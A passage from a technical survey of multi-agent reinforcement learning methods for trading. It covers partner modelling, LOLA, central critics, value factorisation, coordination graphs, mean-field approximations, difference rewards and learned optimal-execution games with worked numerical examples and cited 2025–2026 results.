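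estimated probability of action a = times the partner chose a / all observed actions

Suppose a seller in the game of Chicken has seen its partner sell slowly in 900 of 1,000 rounds, and the partner then starts selling slowly only 40% of the time. Selling slowly immediately becomes the seller's best response, but the seller doesn't switch to it until its estimate of the probability that the partner sells slowly falls below two thirds. That takes about 875 more rounds on average. If the seller counts only the last 100 rounds, it takes about 47, but the estimate is noisier and the seller may switch when the partner's behavior hasn't changed.

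The AWESOME algorithm ("adapt when everybody is stationary, otherwise move to equilibrium") is designed to be both stable and adaptive. It plays the best response while its partners appear stationary and returns to a precomputed equilibrium when they do not. This works in repeated games, but the agent must know the reward functions.

Neural networks can make richer predictions about a partner. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one agent that infers its partner's goal by running its own policy network with the two agents' goals exchanged, and another that uses a separate network to encode the partner's behaviour. They also describe self-play against stored versions of a policy, which prepares an agent for a wider range of partners than training only against the latest version.

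Partner models mainly help an agent find its best response and update it as its partners change. This addresses the failure where one agent could still gain by changing its own strategy. Fictitious play also converges to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games with a common reward, but that equilibrium may be a poor one. Separate firms could build partner models from public order flow, but orders are anonymous, so it is hard to tell whether a rival has changed its strategy or a different rival has arrived.

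### Anticipating the next update

The optimistic gradient applies the forecasting idea from higher-order learning to an agent's own gradient:

θ ← θ + η(2g − g⁻)

where g is the current gradient and g⁻ the previous one. The agent needs only its own gradients, so a firm can use this method without information from rivals.

A more demanding approach models the partner's next update. Ordinary learning raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), the first agent's expected reward under the two agents' current parameters. Papoudakis and colleagues describe methods that instead raise

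V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected gradient step

Zhang and Lesser's 2010 version treats the partner's step, Δθ₂, as fixed. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and co-authors introduced in 2018, also accounts for how changing θ₁ changes that step.

In the transfer example, the first desk's ordinary slope is −0.1x + y. With a step size of 0.5, anticipating the second desk's move changes the slope to −0.6x + 0.95y. LOLA also accounts for the fact that a larger x makes the second desk move further in the direction that hurts the first, which changes the slope to −1.1x + 0.95y. Both methods therefore pull x more strongly towards zero. The table assumes that both desks use the same method with this step size.

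| Method | Factor applied to x² + y² at each update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.15 |
| Anticipated step treated as fixed | 0.72 |
| Optimistic gradient | about 0.51 in the long run |
| LOLA | 0.43 |

The three alternatives converge where the ordinary gradient diverges. The optimistic gradient still diverges for step sizes above about 0.6, and it does not solve the saddle-point problem in linear-quadratic games. When a displacement grows steadily in one direction, successive gradients are similar, so the forecast continues the same movement.

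LOLA can also improve poor payoffs in repeated games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it led agents to tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. Each agent then has a reason to cooperate, because defecting lowers its later reward. If rival market makers learned to cooperate in this way, they could keep spreads wide at customers' expense.

However, LOLA does not always converge. In 2019, Letcher and co-authors proposed Stable Opponent Shaping, which controls how much of LOLA's extra term enters the update. According to Papoudakis and colleagues, it has a convergence guarantee and performs at least as well as LOLA.

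These methods need the partner's parameters and reward function, which a rival firm would not reveal. The method in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also accounts for how the agent's own policy will change. It uses partners' parameters during training, or a learned model of them if they are unavailable. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) reports that its version with separate training performed about as well as MADDPG, which trains centrally, while its central version did better. A firm might therefore still be able to anticipate a rival whose parameters are private, but it would have to infer both the rival's policy and how the rival learns.

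### Optimistic and lenient learners

Some learners are optimistic in a different sense, giving more weight to good results than to bad ones. This addresses relative overgeneralisation, where an action looks bad because it does poorly on average across many partner actions, even though it would be best with the right partner action. The penalties in the climbing game cause this problem. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) lists it among the difficulties of multi-agent learning.

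Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate. Buşoniu and colleagues give its update as

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) }

In the climbing game, the first agent's estimates become 11, 7 and 6, and the second agent's become 11, 7 and 5. Both choose their first action and earn 11. An agent changes its policy only when its highest estimate rises, which also prevents two agents from choosing parts of different good solutions. The method reaches an optimal joint policy if rewards are positive, all estimates start at zero and outcomes are deterministic.

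Markets are not deterministic. An order that gains or loses 10 with equal probability is worth 0 on average, but distributed Q-learning would value it at 10 after one gain and choose it over a guaranteed gain of 5.

Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It lowers estimates at a slower rate β than the rate α at which it raises them. If β is a tenth of α and the partner chooses at random, the first agent's estimates for its three actions in the climbing game settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, and the second agent's settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2. Both agents therefore begin to prefer the action that leads to the payoff of 11. If β is more than a seventh of α, the first agent prefers its third action instead.

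Even at a ratio of one tenth, the agent would value the earlier gamble at about 8.2. Lenient learners try to limit this bias by ignoring many bad results early on and fewer as they gain experience.

These methods target poor equilibria more directly than WoLF or sequential updates do. Each agent needs to know only its own actions and rewards, but the methods depend on all agents sharing a common reward. In the game of Chicken, each seller would remember the 7 it once earned by selling fast, so both would sell fast and earn 0. Separate firms could run these methods but would have little reason to expect a good result.

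### Central critics

A central critic separates the effect of an agent's action from the effect of its partner's. In the game of Chicken, a seller's own estimate of the value of selling fast fell from 6.3 to 2.8 when its partner changed policy. A critic that takes both actions as input stores a value of 7 for when only this seller sells fast and 0 for when both do, and these values don't change with the partner's policy.

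Lowe and colleagues built their 2017 method, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), on this idea. Each agent i has a critic that learns towards

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

using the actions that all the current policies would choose in the next state. The agent's policy, which sees only its own observations, then shifts its action in the direction that raises Qᵢ.

Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent then perceives its environment as stationary. This is true of the immediate reward and the next state once the critic knows the joint action. But the value of later states still depends on what the partners will do there, which changes as they learn. The best response changes too, so policies can cycle or settle on a poor equilibrium even if the critic is accurate.

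Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) uses a critic that values the overall state, without taking the joint action as an input. It improves each policy by maximising the average of

min [ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

A is the estimated advantage of an action, and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, an agent that chose a good action half the time gets no further credit for raising the action's probability above 0.6 in that update. This limit also slows the changes the agent's partners face. Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same update, but each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations.

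A firm can build a central critic for its own traders. Rival firms would have to pool private observations to build one, but a researcher can build one for simulated rivals. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a simulation of the European carbon market, uses a central critic that receives all agents' observations and outputs a separate value for each agent. It also uses IPPO, which is simpler, has fewer settings to tune, and is closer to how separate companies could learn.

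### Independent PPO against central critics

In 2020, De Witt and co-authors reported that IPPO matched or beat leading methods that train agents jointly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of cooperative combat tasks. This suggested that agents can ignore their partners and still perform well when each policy changes slowly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes independent learning as both useful and dangerous.

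The StarCraft tasks may have been too easy to settle the question. In 2023, Ellis and co-authors found that agents could solve many of them with a fixed sequence of actions, without using their observations. A central critic's extra information is unlikely to help much on such tasks. Ellis and co-authors redesigned the tasks to make hidden information matter more.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined this objection across 37 tasks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with ten seeds and settings tuned for each task. They compared policies with and without memory, since an agent that must infer hidden information should benefit from remembering what it has seen. Memory improved performance by a statistically significant amount in only 16 tasks.

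| Group of tasks | Tasks where memory helped |
|---|---|
| Small navigation and communication tasks | 3 of 3 |
| Combat tasks based on StarCraft | 12 of 12 |
| Simulated robots controlled by several agents | 1 of 5 |
| The card game Hanabi | 0 of 1 |
| Cooking in Overcooked | 0 of 16 |

The combat tasks all benefited from memory, so the result does not simply repeat the earlier criticism. The redesign also had less effect than intended on one measure. One agent's private information helped predict another's actions in two thirds of the old combat tasks and two thirds of the new ones.

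A task can be hard even when the audit finds no gain. Hanabi depends heavily on hidden cards, but Tessera and colleagues conclude that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of memory there. A test with ten seeds can also miss a small improvement. Still, the audit shows that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that agents have learned to infer what their partners know.

Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. *CAMAR* (2025) tested agents that steer around obstacles to their destinations. MAPPO did best among the multi-agent learning methods, followed by IPPO. MADDPG and a similar method, multi-agent soft actor–critic, had lower success rates and took longer than their independent versions. One explanation in *CAMAR* is that a single critic has to estimate the value of the combined states and actions of all agents, so its input grows with each added agent.

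In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, MAPPO and IPPO both performed well in most scenarios, but IPPO did better in three: "crossfire", "vsrangers" and "ambush". *TABX* attributes the difference to what each agent can see and what state information is available in training. By contrast, MAPPO learned faster and kept a higher long-term reward than independent learners in the board game of *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), which mixes cooperation and competition.

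Some of the variation may come from implementation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that small choices can determine whether an algorithm converges. MAPPO and MADDPG also differ in more than their critics, so MADDPG's poor results in *CAMAR* are evidence against that design at that scale rather than against central critics in general. MAPPO and IPPO are easier to compare because they use the same policy update, and neither consistently outperforms the other. A firm training its own traders therefore needs IPPO as a baseline before it adds a critic that must process every trader's data.

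## Surveyed remedies for large joint spaces, and their tests

A critic for ten agents with 18 actions each has 3.6 trillion joint actions to value in every state. V-learning avoids this by never valuing a joint action. Other methods estimate the combined effect of the agents' actions from smaller parts, and each relies on an assumption about how agents affect one another.

### Adding up separate scores

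Value factorisation is for agents with a common reward. Each agent scores its own actions, and training fits some combination of these scores to the team's total. The simplest combination is the sum in value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced:

Q_tot(a₁, …, a_N) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Q_N(a_N)

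Each score also depends on what the agent has observed. The sum is highest when every agent picks its own highest-scoring action, so nobody has to search the joint actions, and ten quoters need only 180 scores.

VDN's sum cannot represent two actions that are worth more together than separately. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which two agents earn 8 if both choose their second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A sum could match these payoffs only if 0 + 8 equalled 1 + 1. When the agents play at random, the best-fitting sum gives the best joint action a value of 6.5 instead of 8. In a two-step test, the first agent chose between this game and one that always paid 7. VDN learned a value of about 6.5 for this game, so the agent chose the game that paid 7.

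QMIX earned 8 in the same test. It allows any combination of the scores that satisfies

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A mixing network with non-negative weights combines the agents' scores, and the weights can depend on the full state. The network is needed only during training, because afterwards each agent can find its part of the best joint action from its own scores.

Under this condition, an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its partner does at the same moment. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, tested QMIX on a common-reward game that violates it:

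| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is an agent's best choice if its partner also chooses A and its worst choice otherwise. QMIX learned a value of −12 for both agents choosing A, when the actual reward is 12, and the agents ended up with a reward of 0.

This happens because some joint actions are played far more often than others. Suppose both agents favour B and explore 10% of the time, choosing among the three actions at random. Each then plays A one time in 30, so one agent plays A alone 58 times as often as both play it together. A fit that cannot match every cell therefore gets the 12 wrong in order to match the more frequent penalties. The same problem occurs when VDN is applied to Claus and Boutilier's climbing game. Its closest fit to random play gives −9.2 for the joint action that pays 11, and 8.8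 for the one that pays 5.

A game can violate the condition without misleading the agents. The venue game violates it because each trader's better venue depends on where the other goes. For an equivalent game, *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best fit assigns 1 to one of the two good joint actions and 1/3 to the other three joint actions. Three of the four values are wrong, but the agents still choose a good joint action.

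### Repairs to QMIX

Rashid and colleagues give the best joint action full weight in the fit and all others a smaller weight α. They prove that for some α above zero, an exact fit to the true values always picks out the best joint action. Setting these weights requires already knowing the best joint action, so their practical versions train a second value network without the monotonicity condition and use it to guess which joint actions should get full weight.

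*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such guesses can fail. It calls a joint action stable if refitting the values around it leads the agents to choose it again. For one version of Weighted QMIX, it gives a game in which the best joint action is not stable at any α. QPLEX, a more flexible factorisation, can have several stable joint actions that are far from the best. With ResQ, which adds a correction term to QMIX, only the best joint action is stable. However, other fits with equally low error lead away from it, so agents can find it and then lose it.

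Their own method fits the values in several rounds. After the agents settle on a joint action, it subtracts that action's payoff from all the others and sets negative results to zero. In the climbing game, if the agents first settle on the joint action that pays 5, the new values are 6 for the best joint action, 2 and 1 for the two that pay 7 and 6, and zero everywhere else, including where the −30 penalties were. Any joint action with a positive value is then an improvement on the first.

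The drawback is that agents can no longer act separately. Each one needs to know what the whole team chose in the previous round, and they have to confirm the improvement with a joint value estimate before anyone acts. Two desks at one firm could do this if they had time to exchange proposals before each order.

Tao and colleagues tested the multi-round method on random one-step games with very few positive payoffs. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions had positive payoffs. The method found the best one every time, while QMIX ended near the smallest positive payoff. With five agents, 5 of 3,125 joint actions had positive payoffs, and the method still usually found the best. When those five agents had eight actions each, only 8 of 32,768 did, which was too few to find reliably, and better factorisation does not help agents that never try the good joint action.

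In the eight-agent hunting task, a capture needs at least two agents, and an agent that attempts one alone incurs a penalty. All methods did well without the penalty. At a penalty of 5, the multi-round method did best, while the earlier methods learned to avoid capturing and earned about zero.

Hu and colleagues instead remove the monotonicity condition. They argue that if agents mostly follow their current estimates, fits that point to a poor joint action are unstable and learning moves away from them. Their variant recovered the table above correctly, including the 12. The proof is less convincing than the experiment because it covers only games with one state and assumes that in any poor joint action, some agent can raise the payoff by changing its own choice. But in their own table, an agent that switches from B to A alone loses 12.

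Their variant also won more often than QMIX on three StarCraft maps and did better on three football tasks, with five runs each. But it had two other changes, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a different learning target. Hu and colleagues report that a higher exploration rate alone did not help QMIX. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the gain, but the bonus may still account for part of it.

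### Values for pairs of agents

A coordination graph keeps a separate term for each pair of agents whose actions interact. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, use this form, apart from constant factors:

Q(s, a) = Σ fᵢ(aᵢ | s) + Σ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ | s)

The first sum runs over agents and the second over linked pairs. With no links, the formula reduces to VDN. The table shows how many values ten quoters need in one state.

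| Representation | Values per state |
|---|---|
| Every joint action | 3.6 trillion |
| All 45 pairs, plus separate scores | 14,760 |
| Nine pairs in a line, plus separate scores | 3,096 |
| Separate scores only | 180 |

The agents still have to find the joint action with the highest total, which they do by passing messages. For each action a neighbour might take, an agent reports the best total it and the agents behind it could achieve. If the agents are linked in a line or a tree, this finds the exact maximum. If the links form loops, the messages may never settle, although averaging or damping them often helps. One round of messages among ten fully linked quoters takes on the order of 23,000 operations by Böhmer and colleagues' formula.

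For two agents, the pair table is the full joint table, so it can represent the climbing game exactly. Pair tables fail when the reward depends jointly on three or more actions. Suppose three traders each earn 1 if an odd number of them choose venue A, and 0 otherwise. If the third trader chooses A with probability 1/2, the reward is 1 half the time whatever the other two do, so all the entries in every pair table are equal.

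Designers usually decide in advance which agents to link. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a method that instead learns the strength of each link from the agents' observations. This method would suit a market where two desks affect each other only on days when they trade the same stock.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested pairwise graphs with 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding. All pairs shared one network, so its size did not grow with the number of agents. With three agents, the method covered 70–82% of landmarks at 93–99% safety, a range that none of the five baselines reached. With ten agents, MAPPO matched the method's coverage at some settings, but its results varied more between evaluation runs.

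The graph may not be the only reason the method did better. The method also trained on each agent's estimated contribution to coverage, whereas MAPPO trained on shared rewards. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also used smaller agents in larger teams, which made collisions easier to avoid for every method. Their convergence theorem assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. That assumption fails for sellers in one order book whenever their trades move the price.

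The single controller of Zhao and colleagues coordinates actions without listing pairs. It draws each agent's action separately, given the shared plan c:

π(a | o) = π(c | o) · Π πᵢ(aᵢ | o, c)

In the venue game, the plan could specify which trader goes to A. The number of action outputs grows with the sum of the lengths of the agents' action lists, but the controller needs every agent's observations at every step.

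### Replacing the others with their average

Mean-field methods shrink the problem further by treating the rest of the population as one average agent. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the two steps. The value is first split into pairs, and then the average action ā stands in for the individual partners:

Q(s, a, a₁, …, a_N) = (1/N) Σ Q(s, a, aₖ) ≈ Q(s, a, ā)

If traders choose between selling slowly and selling fast, ā is the fraction selling fast. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) updates this smaller value much as Q-learning does:

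Q(s, a, ā) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, ā) + α [r + γ v(s′)]

where v(s′) is the expected value of the next state under the agents' current policies. There is a circularity here, since the agent needs the average to choose its action and the average depends on everyone's choices. Agents get round it by responding to the previous step's average.

This also works when agents have their own rewards. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the average covers actions but not states. A seller would know how many others sold fast a moment ago but not how much the others have left to sell.

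If the list of actions is fixed and ā records the frequency of each, the second step introduces no error, provided the split into pairs is correct. The error that depends on population size arises because the agent plans for the expected average, while the actual average differs by chance. Suppose N traders each independently sell fast with probability one half. The fraction selling fast then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 16 percentage points for 10 traders, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000.

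The effect on average costs shrinks faster. If a trader's cost is the square of the fraction selling fast, the mean-field estimate is 0.25 and the true average with N traders is 0.25 + 0.25/N. The estimate is about 9% too low with ten traders and 1% too low with 100.

The agents' independence matters as much as their number. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that neighbours choose independently, given the population's average policy. Traders who react to the same news violate this assumption. If every pair of traders' choices has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below about 15.8 points, however large the population, so even a million such traders are no more predictable than ten independent ones.

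The approximation fails similarly when a few traders are large. If one trader accounts for 40% of volume and 99 others share the rest equally, the share of volume sold fast has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about the same as with six equal traders. Adding more small traders barely changes this. An unweighted average over traders would be even worse, because it would count the large trader as 1% of the market. The large trader also cannot treat the average as given, because its own orders change that average. A firm running two large execution agents can use mean-field methods to model the many smaller traders around them, but the two agents need separate terms.

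### Ignoring distant agents

If agents form a network, distance gives another reason to drop some of them. Suppose each agent's reward depends on its own state and action, and its next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours. A change made k links away then needs k steps to arrive. With rewards that vary by at most R per step, it can alter the agent's discounted total by no more than

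γᵏ R / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, an agent 22 links away can affect at most a tenth of the total range. This decline is slow, but influence often also fades at each link, for example when a price move in one stock shifts a related stock by less. In a task that ends after ten steps, an agent can ignore any other agent more than ten links away.

If quoting agents are arranged in a line and each considers only its immediate neighbours, an agent in the middle has 18³ = 5,832 joint actions to value. This might describe market makers in a chain of related bonds. In a single order book, any trader can take the orders that another was waiting for, so all traders are neighbours and the method does not reduce the number of joint actions.

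### One network for many agents

With parameter sharing, similar agents use one network, which is trained on the experience of all of them. A network shared by ten quoters gets ten times as much data per episode as a network used by only one. This assumes that a good policy for one agent is also good for another in the same situation. Designers usually add an agent number to the observations so that agents can still take different roles, as in the venue game.

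*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) shares one policy among all buildings of the same type. Training policies for two types, with a million steps of PPO each, took a total of 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor. The same two policies then controlled from 7 to 1,000 buildings. The buildings coordinate by agreeing on one number, the weight that each puts on a shared constraint, much as traders respond to a common price. Running time grew linearly with the number of buildings, and the buildings reached a common weight at every size. Neither result measures how good the decisions of 1,000 buildings were.

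### Learned messages

Agents can also learn what to tell one another. They send vectors of numbers, and training adjusts the sender's network according to how its message affected the result. One bit is enough to solve the venue game if the first trader announces its venue before the second chooses. Communication requires a channel that stays open while the agents trade, and it requires common interests, because a rival would gain by sending misleading messages.

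If every agent messages every other agent, ten agents send 90 messages at each step and 100 agents send 9,900. *SCoUT* (2026) limits this by grouping agents, and in its battle task it divides a team of N into about √N groups. Its tests go up to 100 agents on each side, whereas earlier results for structured communication on that benchmark typically stopped at 64.

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses QMIX to choose how the language models in a team communicate. Each model has six options, such as working alone, querying one other model or broadcasting to all, and the shared reward is accuracy minus a penalty for the text generated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the team scored 20.8%, against 19.2% for both Microsoft Agent Framework and LangGraph. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether another method of learning the connections would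 have done as well.

### Paying each agent for its contribution

Dividing up the value function does not tell an agent whether it helped. A difference reward does this directly:

Dᵢ = total reward − total reward without agent i's action

Suppose a firm earns 10 if at least one of its traders covers venue A, 6 for venue B and 4 for venue C. Traders 1 and 2 are at A, and trader 3 is at B.

| | Common reward | Total without this trader | Difference reward |
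|---|---|---|---|
| **Trader 1 (A)** | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| **Trader 2 (A)** | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| **Trader 3 (B)** | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The common reward gives each of the three traders 16, although one of the traders at A is redundant. If trader 2 moves to C, the total rises from 16 to 20 and trader 2's difference reward rises from 0 to 4. Any move by trader 2 changes both by the same amount, because the subtracted amount does not depend on what trader 2 does. The firm's total is therefore an exact potential for the game between the traders.

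Difference rewards also remove noise. In the earlier example where 101 agents each earn the team a point for picking the better venue, an agent's difference reward is its own point, so the other 100 agents' random choices don't affect it.

Difference rewards don't solve coordination, though. Traders 1 and 2 both earn nothing at A, so both may move to C at once, which would cut the total from 16 to 10. Poor equilibria also remain, since a trader that could not raise the total by moving alone cannot raise its difference reward either. Calculating the rewards also requires an estimate of what would have happened without each agent. In a simulator this can mean an extra run per agent, and in a live market nobody can observe it. Replaying a recorded order book without one trader's orders is only a rough substitute, because the other traders would have acted differently.

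### What happens as teams grow

The number of agents does not reliably predict how hard a task is. Training for a thousand buildings took less than half an hour and needed only two policies. But *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) tests at most four agents, in a survival game that includes trading between them, and finds that popular algorithms struggle with exploration, long-term planning and credit assignment.

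Adding agents can even help. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares MAPPO, which has a central critic, with independent PPO on delivery tasks. The table shows the average and spread of deliveries per episode.

| Task | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny map, 2 agents | 3.40 ± 5.12 | 2.72 ± 1.71 |
| Tiny map, 4 agents | 4.70 ± 6.22 | 18.53 ± 12.70 |
| Small map, 4 agents | 0.12 ± 0.31 | 2.71 ± 1.89 |

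On the tiny map, doubling the team raised independent PPO's deliveries almost sevenfold and MAPPO's by about 40%. The spreads are so wide that we can conclude little from the two-agent result, but the four-agent results give no sign that a central critic becomes more useful as the team grows.

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in training data. It studies agents that must together reach a set of targets. Its method, SALT, trains one shared policy that takes a single agent to any given target and estimates the cost of the trip. A standard algorithm then finds the lowest-cost assignment of agents to targets. Ten agents and ten targets have 3.6 million possible assignments, but the algorithm's running time grows only with the cube of the team size.

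The tests compared SALT with MAPPO on teams of 2 to 128 agents, using a grid that grew with the team to keep the density of targets about constant. Both methods used PPO. SALT reached the same success rates as MAPPO with up to 480 times fewer interactions with the environment, and got 99% of agents to their targets even with 128 agents. MAPPO failed to reach 70% with eight agents in two billion interactions.

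SALT's advantage over MAPPO was built-in knowledge of the task. Its designers split the problem into assignment and travel and supplied an exact solver for assignment, while MAPPO had to discover both the split and a way to solve the assignment. More simulation doesn't explain the gain, since SALT used far less of it. Nor does the choice of learning algorithm. In a separate test with seven agents, four versions of SALT built on different algorithms performed about equally well, and cut average travel times by 23–61% compared with six multi-agent methods, including QMIX, VDN and mean-field Q-learning.

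Pezzetti and colleagues also trained SALT with 20 delivery vehicles on a map of southern Manhattan with 2,087 intersections, then ran it on fleets of 1 to 100 without retraining. Compared with fixed shortest-path routes, median travel time improved by 14.8% with one vehicle and 21.3% with 100. A single vehicle with one delivery has nothing to coordinate, so most of the improvement probably came from better routing through traffic lights and congestion. The researchers did not run the multi-agent baselines on this map because doing so would have taken too much computation.

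The theory behind SALT assumes that one agent's movements do not affect another's. Pezzetti and colleagues show that the method stays close to optimal when such effects are weak, though the possible loss grows as the effects get stronger. A firm could reasonably use it to assign orders to venues whose prices hardly affect each other. But several sellers in one order book affect each other through price impact, which the theory leaves out and which is the main cost they are trying to control.

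## Simulated sales of one asset by two learners

The Almgren–Chriss model, a standard model of execution costs, links sellers through price impact, which SALT's theory leaves out. With two sellers, the model becomes a game. Researchers can compute both the game's Nash equilibrium and its cheapest joint schedule, so they can measure how far trained agents end up from each.

### Why both sellers hurry

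Each seller starts with q₀ shares and must sell them all within N periods. If S is the price at the start of a period and V is the total that both sell during it, then

price received = S − aV

next price = S − κV + noise

A sale's temporary impact on the price is gone by the next period, but its permanent impact stays. A seller's cost is the value of its shares at the starting price minus the cash it receives for them. Each seller minimises its own expected cost, so each agent has its own reward. The game is linear-quadratic, and gradient learners may never converge in games of this class.

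Suppose each seller has 300 shares and two periods, and a and κ are both $0.001. The price in the second period is then always 60 cents below the starting price, because each of the 600 shares lowers it by 0.1 cents, whichever period it is sold in. The price in the first period depends on how many shares the two sell in that period. The table gives each seller's cost in dollars, with the row seller's first.

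| | Partner sells 150 first | Partner sells 200 first |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller sells 150 first** | 135, 135 | 142.50, 130 |
| **Seller sells 200 first** | 130, 142.50 | 140, 140 |

If both sellers sell 150 shares in each period, each gets 30 cents below the starting price for the first 150. A seller that moves 50 shares from the second period to the first gets 25 cents more for each of them, a gain of $12.50. This also lowers the first-period price by 5 cents, which costs the seller $7.50 on its other 150 early shares. Its partner loses $7.50 too, but the seller has no reason to count that loss. Both therefore sell early, and each pays $140 instead of $135, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Selling 200 shares in the first period is the best response to a partner who does the same, even when sellers can split their shares between the periods in any way.

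Most of the experiments below use ten periods, 100 shares per seller, a starting price of $10, a = 0.002 and κ = 0.001. If both sellers follow the same schedule, each pays

κq₀² + (2a − κ) × (sum of its squared sales)

The sum is smallest when all sales are equal, which gives a cost of $13 on shares worth $1,000. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) shows that equal selling also minimises the sellers' combined cost in its version of the game, where temporary impact comes only from a seller's own sales.

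The Nash cost depends on how often the sellers can trade and whether they can react to each other. *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation* (Schied and Zhang, 2013) solves the game for continuous trading, and some experiments divide that solution into ten steps. Solving the ten-step game directly gives a faster selling schedule. The schedule is faster still if the sellers can react to each other during the sale (a closed-loop equilibrium) instead of committing to schedules at the start (an open-loop equilibrium). In the closed-loop case, a seller that sells one more share at the start can expect its partner to sell about 0.14 fewer in the next period, which is a further reason to sell early.

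| Benchmark | Shares sold in the first period | Cost per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selling | 10.0 | $13.00 |
| Continuous-time Nash schedule, cut into ten steps | 18.9 | $13.66 |
| Ten-step Nash equilibrium, fixed schedules | 22.4 | $14.14 |
| Ten-step Nash equilibrium, sellers who react | 27.3 | $14.90 |

Two agents that each paid $14 would do worse than Nash on the second line and better on the last two.

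### Common and opposed rewards

In an early experiment, Bao and Liu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, trained two actor–critic agents to sell 500,000 shares each over 60 days, trading once a day. Total and individual costs changed little when both agents received the average of their two rewards instead of their own.

Bao and Liu then made the agents compete. At each step, the agent with the higher reward kept it, and the other received its own reward minus the higher one. After 1,500 episodes, both agents still sold at a reasonable cost. By about episode 2,000, one had learned to outperform the other, and the total cost rose. When training ended after 10,000 episodes, the total cost was about twice its earlier level, and one agent sold everything on the first day. Both agents had higher costs than they had with independent rewards.

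The second result shows that a badly designed reward can leave both agents worse off. The first result is weak evidence about cooperation, because the agents' best cost was still about 20% above the known optimum, more than the gap between equal selling and Nash in the table above. Lillo and Macrì also object that the price model ignores the effect of the agents' combined sales on permanent impact. Without that effect, sellers have much less to gain from slowing down together.

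### Two deep Q-learners

Lillo and Macrì left the rewards separate and asked whether agents would reach the Nash equilibrium unaided. Each agent used double deep Q-learning, in which one neural network chooses actions and a second, updated less often, evaluates them. An agent observed the period, its own remaining shares and the current price, but nothing about its partner. A coin toss decided which agent traded first in each period. Lillo and Macrì trained 20 separate pairs for 5,000 episodes at each of three noise levels and then tested them with learning switched off.

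With almost no noise, both sellers' average costs in most pairs fell between the Nash benchmark and the cost of equal selling. Economists call such outcomes supra-competitive because the agents do better than they would under competition. With moderate noise, about half the pairs reached such outcomes. In the rest, one agent sold quickly and paid less than the Nash cost, while the slower one paid more. At the highest noise level, costs varied widely from episode to episode, though many pairs' average costs were still below the Nash cost.

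Averaged over all runs, the schedules were close to equal selling at every noise level. A fast seller and a slow one also average out to roughly equal selling, so this average can be misleading. The noise was also fairly mild. At its highest, it moved the price by about one cent per period, while two sellers who each sell ten shares move it by two cents.

Lillo and Macrì also tested agents at a noise level they had not trained with. Most pairs remained below the Nash cost, and their schedules depended more on the noise in training than on the noise in testing.

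Lillo and Macrì's agents explored by trying quantities near equal selling, which could have steered them towards it. When they centred exploration on the Nash schedule instead, the average schedules still ended near equal selling, so exploring near equal selling does not explain the result.

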